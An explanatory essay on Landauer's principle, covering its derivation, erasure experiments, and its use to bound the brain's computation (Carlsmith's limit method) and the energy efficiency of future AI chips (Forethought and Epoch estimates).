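# Landauer's principle as a limit on brain computation and AI hardware

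## What Landauer's principle says and what it puts a price on

Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat that a machine releases when it erases one bit of information, whatever the machine's materials or design. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published it in 1961. Forecasters of artificial intelligence now use it to estimate how much computation the human brain can be doing on about 20 watts, and how much more efficient AI chips can become. Both estimates come from dividing an amount of energy by the least energy an operation can use. That minimum is easy to derive, but working out which operations it applies to takes more care.

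### From one bit to kT ln 2

A particle in a landscape with two hollows and a barrier between them can store one bit. It represents 0 in the left hollow and 1 in the right, and the two are equally likely. A reset leaves the particle on the left wherever it started. The procedure has to be the same in both cases, because a machine that measured the particle's position and acted on the result would have to store that result and later erase it too.

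Before the reset the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards in only one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the reset lowers the memory's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at absolute temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb heat Q, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives the limit in much the same steps.

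At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. At 310 K, body temperature, the limit is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules.

Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is a special case of a more general rule. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute gave that rule in an interview, the notes of which were published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). For a machine in contact with surroundings at a single temperature T, the minimum energy required is T multiplied by the drop in entropy, however many states there are and whatever their probabilities. Losing one bit of information lowers entropy by k ln 2, so the minimum is kT ln 2 per bit lost, and the number of bits lost can be a fraction.

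### Which operations erase information

Most ordinary logic operations erase information, even without a separate erase command. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10, and if the machine keeps only the output, it can't recover which. Addition also erases information if the machine overwrites the two numbers it added, since a sum of 9 may have come from 4 and 5 or from 2 and 7. Operations whose inputs can't be worked out from their outputs are called irreversible, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat each one releases.

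The minimum heat an operation releases can be calculated from the information it loses. If all four input pairs of the AND gate are equally likely, they hold 2 bits of information. The output is 0 three times in four, so it holds only 0.81 bits. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT, or 3.4 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, by DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, gives the same figure for Landauer's own worked example, which Landauer's paper got wrong. In addition, two random 8-bit numbers hold 16 bits between them. Their sum holds about 8.7 bits, since middling sums are more common than extreme ones, so an adder that keeps only the sum loses about 7.3 bits.

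These figures depend on the odds of each input. Suppose each input of the AND gate is 1 in 99% of cases. The gate still handles two bits per use, but it now loses only about 0.02 bits, because its output is nearly always 1, and an output of 1 means both inputs were 1. DeBenedictis and colleagues give a more extreme example, a simplified artificial synapse made from a magnetic memory cell that changes only when it receives something new. In their example, a signal that could rewrite the cell arrives in 1% of steps, and it differs from what the cell already holds in only 1% of those. The entropy lost per step is 0.0006 k, less than a thousandth of the AND gate's loss at even odds. Counting the bits that a machine handles can therefore greatly overstate the minimum.

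Erasing a predictable bit does not automatically release less heat. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, considers an all-purpose reset applied to a bit whose value was never in doubt. Partway through, the mechanism lowers the barrier, and the particle spreads over both hollows without any work being extracted. The mechanism must then do work to squeeze the particle back into one hollow, which releases the full heat even though the data had no entropy to lose. Hardware releases less heat only if its design exploits what is predictable about the data. For a general-purpose chip on an unknown task, DeBenedictis and colleagues consider it entirely reasonable to assume that 0 and 1 are equally likely.

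Some operations erase no information. A NOT gate flips a bit, and flipping it again restores it. Copying a bit into a blank cell can also be undone, as can replacing y with y + x while keeping x, since subtracting x brings y back. In each case, different starting states lead to different final states, so the memory's entropy does not fall and the second law does not require the entropy of the surroundings to rise. The same is true of moving a bit, which has two possible values both before and after the move. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which charge crossed a resistor without erasing any known information, and dissipated much less than kT ln 2. Bennett adds that any deterministic computation can be rewritten as a chain of such reversible steps, provided it keeps a copy of its input. Whether anyone can build hardware that takes advantage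 of this is disputed.

Wolpert complains that two meanings of "reversible" are widely confused. An operation is logically reversible if its inputs can be recovered from its outputs. A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no new entropy. Resetting a random bit while releasing exactly kT ln 2 of heat is logically irreversible but thermodynamically reversible, since it only moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings. A NOT gate in an ordinary chip is logically reversible but thermodynamically irreversible, because it still wastes energy. Reversible logic removes the theoretical minimum on energy use, but doesn't by itself reduce the energy a device uses.

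### How far the principle is established

Philosophers of physics have argued over the derivation of Landauer's principle since the late 1990s. One objection is that the derivation assumes the second law of thermodynamics and so adds nothing to it. Bennett considers this the best of the objections and largely accepts it, calling the principle in a sense a restatement of the second law. This should not trouble a forecaster, who needs the limit to be true but doesn't need it to be independent of the second law.

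Norton raises the more damaging objection in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*. The usual argument assumes that molecular-scale processes can run with almost no dissipation, so that erasure is the only step where dissipation is unavoidable. Norton argues that thermal fluctuations rule this out. They can push a thermodynamically reversible process backwards as easily as forwards, and forcing it to completion creates far more entropy than k ln 2. On this view, every step creates so much entropy that the extra amount from erasure is negligible.

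Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, replies with a proof that does not take the second law as a premise and leaves the fluctuations in. It treats the memory and its surroundings as one system under the ordinary laws of mechanics, assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory, and works out average heat flows. Write d0 and d1 for the entropy, in units of k, that a reset creates beyond recovery when the bit starts as 0 and as 1. The result is

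e^(-d0) + e^(-d1) ≤ 1

If resetting a bit takes the same energy whether it starts as 0 or 1, that energy is at least ln 2, or 0.69, in units of kT. An engineer can reduce the energy for one starting value only by increasing it for the other. For example, a reset that uses 0.105 kT when the bit is already 0 must use at least 2.30 kT when it is 1. If the bit is 0 nine times in ten, that design can average 0.33 kT, less than half of 0.69 kT. Predictable data can therefore take less energy to erase, because the reset can be designed to use less energy on the more common value.

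Myrvold concedes to Norton that if every available process created much more than k ln 2 of entropy, the theorem would not require any extra dissipation for erasure. But Myrvold argues that a system in contact with a large heat reservoir can come as close to reversibility on average as one likes if the changes are slow enough, even if single runs fluctuate widely. This argument seems better than Norton's. If Norton is right, the true minimum for a molecular-scale step is above kT ln 2, so a ceiling on computation calculated from kT ln 2 would still hold, but it would be looser. But it would not be possible to compute below the limit with reversible steps.

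### Experiments and the cost of speed

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) reported the first direct test of the limit, using a one-bit memory much like the one in the derivation. The researchers held a glass bead, 2 micrometres across, in water with a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, which gave the bead two wells to sit in. At full laser power the barrier between the wells was above 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop across unaided. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser over one second until the barrier fell to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the drag of the fluid pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and calculated the heat from its path and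 the known force, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

Slow erasures came down to the limit, and quick ones cost more. For long enough times the average heat followed

heat = kT ln 2 + B/τ

where τ is the time spent pushing and B is a constant. In the fuller account of 2015, Bérut and colleagues put B at 8.15 kT-seconds. By that fit an erasure costs about 2.3 kT at 5 seconds, 1.5 kT at 10 seconds and just under 1 kT at 30. Doubling the time halves the excess. When they let the fit choose its own end point for infinitely slow erasure, it settled on 0.72 kT, against a theoretical 0.69. Single runs often came in below the limit, and in some the bead even absorbed heat from the water. The limit governs the average.

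The bead in this experiment finished in the right well only about 95% of the time, and incomplete erasure has a lower minimum: at 95% success the bound drops from 0.69 to 0.49 kT. The 2015 figures therefore average only the runs in which the push brought the bead to the right well. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem by using a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to make erasure complete, and found that slow erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they raised and lowered the same barrier but left out the push, so the particle ended up on either side at random and the number of possible states stayed at two. The work in the control tended to 0.05 kT. This is the most persuasive single result in the literature, because the two procedures were nearly identical and only the one that erased information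 required appreciable work.

The control needed about as much extra energy for speed as the real erasure did (fitted constants of 1.48 and 1.39 in the same units). Running faster takes more energy whether or not anything is erased, so reversible steps would also need that extra energy.

The extra work needed to erase a bit quickly depends on the device. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, replaced the bead with a microscopic springboard that vibrates in air 1,090 times a second, and used electrical feedback to give it two resting positions. Its constant B was 4.2 vibration periods, or about 0.004 kT-seconds, which is about two thousand times smaller than the bead's. This device needs about 1.1 kT of work to erase a bit in 9 milliseconds, while the bead needs 20 seconds to erase one with the same amount of work.

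The simple rule fails for resets shorter than about two vibration periods. The springboard doesn't have time to shed heat, so it warms up during the reset, and the standard procedure starts to leave it in the wrong state. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation of the device to find better procedures. Those procedures failed between 0.1% and 1% of the time, and for a reset lasting one period they cut the work to a quarter. The minimum work still rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT if no heat escapes during the reset, plus a term that grows as the reset gets shorter.

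Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, used a similar springboard and erased a bit with 0.54 kT of measured work, 78% of the limit. They conclude that the limit still holds, because the measured work leaves out the erasure of the feedback circuit's memory. They had set the feedback to switch wells slightly late, after the springboard had passed the midpoint. Each late switch drew a little energy out of the springboard and cooled it below room temperature. But a circuit that switches late has to store which well the springboard came from, and that memory has its own entropy. Dago and Bellon point out that when the delay is so long that the measured work falls to zero, erasing the circuit's memory takes exactly kT ln 2.

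None of these measurements includes the power drawn by the lasers, cameras and control electronics, which far exceeds what the bead or springboard dissipates. The measurements confirm the minimum energy needed to erase information, but they are of little use for estimating how much energy a working computer needs.

### What a forecast needs

To turn the limit into a forecast, one divides:

useful operations = energy ÷ (erasures per useful operation × kT ln 2)

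The energy budget is the easiest of the three inputs to determine, because a brain's metabolism and a chip's power draw can both be measured. Temperature has little effect at ordinary values. Raising it from 300 K to 310 K changes the result by about 3%.

The number of erasures per useful operation is the hard quantity to estimate. It is zero for a reversible step, 1.19 for an AND gate with random inputs and about 7.3 for an 8-bit addition that keeps only its sum. The same addition takes more erasures in a circuit whose gates discard their intermediate results. Forecasters usually count computation in floating point operations (FLOP), additions or multiplications of two numbers, each of which takes a great many gates. For the brain, it is not even clear what the operations are. Wolpert accepted dividing the brain's power by kT ln 2 as a first rough cap on its erasures, but told Open Philanthropy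 that a rigorous calculation would take "a large research project".

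## How to bound the brain's computation from its power supply

Joseph Carlsmith (2020) applied Landauer's principle to the brain in a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how much computing power an AI system would need to match human performance. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated the answer in several ways. One of them, the limit method, uses the brain's power supply and the Landauer limit to estimate a ceiling, a number of FLOP/s that should be more than enough.

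### From 20 watts to bit erasures

The first step is to divide the brain's power by the minimum energy released per bit erased. At 310 K that minimum is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 W is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

The calculation has to use body temperature, even for someone standing in the snow. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains that the brain gets rid of its heat through the skull and the blood, and that any colder reservoir inside the head would soon warm up.

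Anders Sandberg published a higher cap of 1.6 × 10^22, using a limit of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, and Carlsmith could not account for the difference. It probably comes from mistakenly multiplying kT by the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which gives 1.29 × 10^-21 joules.

Most estimates of the brain's power consumption lie between 10 and 20 W, and Carlsmith used 20 W because an upper bound should err on the high side. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports a review that found the brain uses only 5% more energy when working on a task than at rest.

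Much of the 20 W doesn't go to computation, however. Carlsmith cites rough estimates that upkeep, such as making proteins and fats, takes 40% of the brain's energy and 25% of the energy used by the cortex's grey matter. The second figure is consistent with *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network*, which estimates that more than 70% of cortical energy goes directly to processing signals. Subtracting 40% leaves 12 W and lowers the cap to 4 × 10^21 erasures per second.

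The cap is much lower still if we count only the energy the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses for signalling. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a fibre and act on other cells at junctions called synapses. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated that spikes and their effects account for 13% of the neocortex's energy use, and that the neocortex accounts for 44% of the brain's. If only that signalling energy is used for computation, the budget is 1.1 W and the cap is about 4 × 10^20.

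This lower figure is a worse ceiling because it depends on more assumptions about how the brain works. It leaves out any computation outside the neocortex. It also leaves out the 38% of neocortical energy that, by Lennie's count, maintains the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells, even though neurons need that voltage to respond to their inputs. Using the full 20 W avoids having to decide which processes count as computing, but the resulting ceiling may be more than ten times too high.

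Wolpert accepted this division as a rough first cap, with some technical reservations. Landauer's principle applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas the brain takes in new information continuously and its total entropy hardly changes. The brain's bits are also correlated over long distances, and it is in contact with more than one heat bath. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the cap holds in a simplified picture where the brain does one computation at a time and each begins with fresh input.

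### From erasures to FLOP/s

If the brain were a computer performing ordinary FLOPs, the second step would be to divide again, by the number of erasures per operation.

| What each operation erases | Erasures per operation | Operations per second on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per FLOP | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| One of the two inputs to an 8-bit FLOP | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| All bits lost inside an efficient 8-bit digital multiplier | 512 | 1 × 10^19 |
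| One bit per transistor in an ordinary 8-bit digital multiplier | about 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

The second row assumes that a multiplication erases 8 bits, the length of one input. The third row adds the intermediate results that a circuit discards. Carlsmith takes this figure from a study of multiplier designs, in which the most efficient design erased 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. The last row uses Carlsmith's count of 3,000 transistors and his observation that present-day chips erase about one bit whenever a transistor switches. If each transistor switches once per multiplication, dividing 7 × 10^21 by 3,000 gives about 2 × 10^18.

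The lower rows of the table describe more wasteful computers, not progressively better bounds on the brain. An analogue circuit, which represents numbers as electric currents, can do the same 8-bit multiplication with 4 to 8 transistors, and nobody knows whether the brain's methods are closer to the digital circuit or the analogue one. Carlsmith gives the digital multiplier figures little weight for this reason. The first row is the best one to use because it assumes the least.

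### Why the brain might need more FLOPs than it erases bits

Even the first row does not yet bound the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain may do useful work that erases very few bits but that a computer could reproduce only with a great many FLOPs. Carlsmith compares this to rebuilding a bridge. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, you can infer almost nothing from the mortar about how many bricks a new bridge would need, because steel may need far less mortar for the same strength.

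Such work exists in principle. Splitting a number into its two prime factors can take a computer an enormous number of steps, yet it loses no information, since multiplying the factors restores the number. Carlsmith also notes that an easy conversion from erasures to FLOPs would prove too much, because the energy any physical system dissipates would then limit the computation needed to simulate it. An insulated box of gas gives off no heat, but simulating its molecules one by one would still take an enormous amount of computation.

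Carlsmith needs two further premises. The first is that the brain's smallest useful operations erase at least one bit each, on average. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about such an operation. Together they imply that 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough. Most of the debate has been about the first premise, which Carlsmith supports in two ways.

### Whether useful operations erase bits

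Some of the experts expected any useful computation to erase a lot of information. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the software people write is full of irreversible steps, and that perception consists largely of throwing information away. For example, when trillions of photons bounce off a rock flying towards someone's head, the brain has to turn them into a decision to dodge left or right. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, expected roughly one erasure per operation, because computers don't generally do a long series of complicated things with one bit before erasing it (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, 2020).

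The rock example implies a large total number of erasures, but it doesn't show how many occur per operation, which is what the premise is about. A brain that discards trillions of bits could still perform thousands of reversible steps for each bit it erases.

The number of bits per operation also depends on what counts as an operation. Lennie estimates that the neocortex has enough energy for each neuron to fire an average of only 0.16 times per second. A neuron firing at random at that rate spikes in about one millisecond out of 6,000, so its output carries only about 0.002 bits per millisecond. An operation defined as one neuron's update in one millisecond can therefore erase far less than a bit, but if each spike counts as an operation, the same output comes to about 14 bits per operation.

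Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, raised a different objection. Engineers see reversible steps as a burdensome addition because their machines already erase bits, but evolution did not start from such machines. If proteins could multiply matrices reversibly, brains might have relied on them from the start, and reversible matrix multiplications are as useful for deep learning as any others. Kaplan did not find this a helpful example of what the brain could be doing. Carlsmith concluded that the premise is plausible but that these arguments do not settle it. That seems fair, since the arguments rest mainly on experience with human-made computers.

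### How much energy the brain's parts use

The other argument for the bound does not depend on erasure. If the brain's smallest useful operations each release at least 0.69 kT of heat, then 20 W again allows at most 7 × 10^21 of them per second. This premise is easier to check, because biologists have estimated how much energy the brain's parts use.

Cells carry energy in ATP, a molecule that releases about 25 kT when it splits. Lennie estimated that one spike in the human neocortex uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, or about 6 × 10^10 kT. About half of that energy is used to restore the balance of ions in the receiving cells, and a third is used to send the spike along the fibre.

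One spike reaches thousands of synapses, so its whole energy shouldn't be compared with that of a single FLOP. Lennie assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, half of which fail to respond to any given spike. Dividing the spike's energy among the 8,750 that do respond gives about 7 × 10^6 kT each, or ten million times the Landauer limit. If reproducing one of these synaptic events took 100 FLOPs, the brain would still be using 100,000 times the limit per FLOP. An older estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, gives a similar range of 10^5 to 10^8 kT for each bit that a cell or synapse handles.

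Splitting one ATP molecule releases as much energy as 36 bit erasures require at Landauer's limit, and Christiano was very willing to bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. If Christiano is right, fewer than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's computation. This argument would also cover computation hidden inside cells, provided that it runs on ATP.

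Some biological machinery works much closer to the limit. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of it. Carlsmith also cites Bennett's claim that the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA can run on considerably less than kT per step. But these machines work molecule by molecule along a template, while a neuron has to send its signal over a distance and make it stand out from noise. Kaplan argued to Open Philanthropy that boosting a signal above noise necessarily produces waste heat, as does the chemical diffusion that synapses rely on.

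A few of the experts doubted the bound. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that the brain might contain nearly reversible processes that play some part in thinking, though he leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model could leave them out. Stephen Larson and David Wallace doubted that Landauer's principle could give a useful cap at all. Nobody has found nearly reversible processes of this kind in neurons. The evidence against them is indirect, but the margin is large, since most of the brain's computation would have to happen outside the known signals, at less than a millionth of the energy.

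Carlsmith finds the hardware arguments stronger than the algorithmic ones, but admits that they hardly use Landauer's principle. They convert energy directly into operations without counting erasures, which leaves no special reason to use 0.69 kT as the energy per operation. A figure based on measured energy use would give a much lower cap. For example, if every synaptic event uses 7 × 10^6 kT, then 20 W allows at most 7 × 10^14 of them per second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs each, that is 7 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. But this calculation assumes that synaptic events are the operations that matter, and the limit method was attractive because it did not need that assumption.

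### Which estimates the bound excludes

Carlsmith's main alternative was to estimate the FLOP/s needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. This gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and rougher comparisons with artificial vision systems gave similar numbers. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed.

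The cap of 7 × 10^21 is 70,000 times the top of that main range, so it can't help anyone choose a value within the range. Kaplan compared the method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election at the population of the world, but still thought it a useful reply to people who say the brain's computation could be almost anything.

The estimates that the cap rules out come mostly from detailed biological simulation. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a conference how much detail a working copy of a brain would need. The answers clustered around three levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would take 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s to simulate. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. If the cap holds, matching human performance clearly doesn't require 10^25 or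 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Simulating every molecule may well take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, but the brain's abilities would not depend on most of that detail.

The 10^22 estimate exceeds the cap by less than a factor of two, which is too little to rule it out given how roughly the figures are rounded. Two other high estimates fall below the cap. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, suggested that each neuron might be equivalent to a small neural network that trains itself, which would bring the total to 10^20. Carlsmith got 10^21 by taking an artificial network that other researchers had trained to predict one simulated neuron's output and scaling it up to the whole brain. Excluding these two estimates requires Christiano's figure of 2 × 10^19, which depends on a judgement about ATP rather than on Landauer's principle.

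Carlsmith based the probability of under 10% partly on the limit, but also relied heavily on the experts' confidence and on the lower estimates from other methods. He warned that the experts were not a representative sample.

### A calculation that puts the brain near the limit

The same arithmetic can go badly wrong when someone uses it to confirm an estimate. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, propose that the brain stores information in repeating patterns of activity in small groups of neurons. From this model they derive a computing power of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They assume that each operation erases two 64-bit numbers, or 128 bits, and calculate the minimum power:

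6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 2.97 × 10^-21 = 2.37 W

By one estimate, the brain uses about 3 W for computing and communication and runs at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit.

For a fixed FLOP/s figure, the minimum power depends entirely on how many bits each operation erases. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would use about 160 times the minimum. If each operation kept its 64-bit result and erased only 64 bits, the brain would use 2.5 times the minimum. The efficient digital multiplier from the table would erase 32,768 bits for numbers of this size, which would raise the minimum to about 600 W, thirty times what the whole brain uses.

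The FLOP/s figure is the bigger problem. Ma and Guo obtained it by assuming that the brain holds 6 × 10^19 bits, processes all of them every 50 milliseconds, and uses three 64-bit numbers per operation. The 64 cancels because it divides the number of operations and multiplies the bits erased in each one. With 8-bit numbers, the model would give eight times as many operations, each erasing an eighth as many bits, and the result would still be 2.37 W. The estimate therefore amounts to a claim that the brain erases two-thirds of its memory twenty times a second.

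The result therefore depends on the assumed size of the memory. Ma and Guo calculated that size by assuming that neurons can distinguish moments one Planck time apart, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, although a spike lasts around a thousandth of a second. Their conservative estimate of the memory is about 900 times smaller. With that estimate, the same formula gives a minimum of 0.0026 W, and the brain uses more than 1,000 times that much power.

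Ma and Guo take it as support for their model that its minimum power, 2.37 W, is close to the actual power, 3 W. But a minimum below the actual power shows only that the model does not violate the second law of thermodynamics, and a model with a much smaller memory would meet that condition more easily.

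## How to estimate the most efficient chip possible

Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but chip manufacturers publish both the operations per second and the power consumption of their chips. Forecasters want to know how much higher the ratio of the two, measured in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), can go.

### Dividing the limit by the bits in a FLOP

The simplest estimate comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note. At room temperature, one joule allows 3 × 10^20 erasures. The note divides this by 10 erasures per 8-bit operation, which is the 8-bit length of one input rounded up to allow for intermediate results. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought puts current chips at 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold gain, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

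Forethought uses this number to estimate how far an intelligence explosion could go, meaning a period of very fast progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. Software might add 12 orders of magnitude and chip technology 6 (rounded down), for a total of 18. Making more chips would add another 5 using solar energy captured on Earth, or 14 using the sun's entire output, for totals of 23 and 32. If chips could improve only 200-fold, the figure Forethought quotes for present technology, the three totals would be about 14, 19 and 28.

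The weak point is the assumption of 10 erasures per FLOP, since the efficient 8-bit multiplier in Carlsmith's report erases 512 bits. At 512 erasures per FLOP, the ceiling falls to 7 × 10^17 FLOP/J and the possible gain falls to 4.8 orders of magnitude. A circuit of ordinary gates could get down to 10 erasures only by undoing most of its intermediate steps. That would make it largely reversible, although Forethought presents its ceiling as the limit for non-reversible computing.

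### Adding up switches and wires

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, started instead from the parts of a chip that use energy. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Their model, developed at the research group Epoch, has one term for transistors and one for the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

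They worked at 4-bit precision, since shorter numbers take less energy and they wanted an optimistic ceiling.

A transistor that held its state with an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 would keep flipping from thermal noise. Reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and earlier studies put the minimum for an irreversible switch between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 J. Ho and colleagues raised the top of that range to 10^-18 J, so their estimated minimum is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. They give the limit as 4 × 10^-21 J, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but this error doesn't affect the range. They assume the chip loses all of the switching energy as heat.

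To estimate the number of switches per operation, they began with a 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates and 12 adders. It needs about 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so the low estimate is 30 switches. The high estimate of 3,000 assumes that every transistor switches and that control logic makes the circuit ten times larger. They checked this tenfold overhead against the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA sells for AI work. It has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 uses ten times as many for each operation as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

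The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length and its capacitance per metre, which has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads since at least 2007. Better insulation could reduce that capacitance by a factor of four at most, but Ho and colleagues allow a factor of ten. They estimated that the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, five times the spacing between neighbouring gates. In the industry's roadmap, that spacing shrinks to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would mean 190 nanometres of wire at the same ratio. If transistors could shrink to 2.5 nanometres across, the wires would shrink to 12.5 nanometres. The model assumes one wire per switch and ignores the much longer wires that lead to memory.

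Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the roadmap projects 0.6. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its on and off currents would then differ only about fourfold, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Studies of real circuits find that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because more current leaks away below that. Ho and colleagues set the low end at 0.1 volts. In their model, leakage is negligible in modern fin-shaped transistors, at about 0.01 W for a chip the size of the H100, compared with about 520 W in an older type of transistor.

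| Quantity | Range | Midpoint on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches, and wires, per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the efficiency and repeats this many times. They sampled the values on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. They also made some quantities rise or fall together, because they didn't know how these depend on one another.

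The median estimate for 4-bit operations was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. A simple multiplier for n-bit numbers needs about n² gates, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the 16-bit median at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, so Ho and colleagues gave even odds that progress would stop before a further 207-fold gain. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. They cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency. At that rate, the 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

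The published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, comes from multiplying by the voltage instead of its square. The formula as written gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. If the simulation contains the same error, it shifts the median by only about a factor of two. Reassuringly, the formula gives 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/J when every quantity is at its worst value. This is almost exactly the H100's efficiency scaled to 4 bits, so the model's most pessimistic case amounts to no further progress.

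### Why the two ceilings are so far apart

At the midpoints in the table, 300 switches use 5.2 × 10^-17 J and 300 wires use 5.5 × 10^-17 J. Each switch uses 60 times the Landauer limit, and charging each wire uses 64 times the limit. If transistors could switch at the Landauer limit, the switches would use almost no energy, but the wires would use as much as before, so the chip's efficiency would not quite double. Epoch's ceiling therefore depends on the wires and on the energy needed for reliable switching, and hardly at all on the Landauer limit.

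At 8-bit precision, Epoch's median is 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, so Forethought's ceiling is about 26,000 times higher. Epoch's midpoints imply 1,200 switches per 8-bit operation, 120 times the 10 erasures Forethought counts. Each switch and its wire together use 124 times the Landauer limit, while each of Forethought's erasures uses exactly the limit. Together, these two differences account for a factor of about 15,000. The remaining factor of about two comes from the simulation, whose median is lower than the midpoints suggest, partly because the larger of the two terms dominates each total.

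Forethought's ceiling would apply to a future technology with almost no wiring losses and almost no wasted erasures. Epoch's ceiling is more useful for forecasting the next two decades, although even its midpoints assume much shorter wires than the roadmap projects for 2037.

### How close conventional transistors are to their limit

Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher who spoke to Carlsmith, is more pessimistic about conventional chips. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimate that these chips are only about a factor of ten from their ultimate efficiency limit. They see a twofold gain left on the industry's roadmap, then perhaps another fourfold gain before thermal noise becomes a problem.

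Their tenfold figure is for the energy of one logic signal, while Epoch's 207-fold figure is for a whole arithmetic operation. On the roadmap, the energy of a signal levels off at about 2 × 10^-16 J around 2030, which is 70,000 times the Landauer limit. Epoch's median allows about the same energy for a whole 4-bit FLOP. A signal takes far more energy than the transistor channels that produce it, because it also has to charge wires, the rest of the logic cell and the inputs of other gates. Frank and Edwards put this overhead at a factor of 30 to 40.

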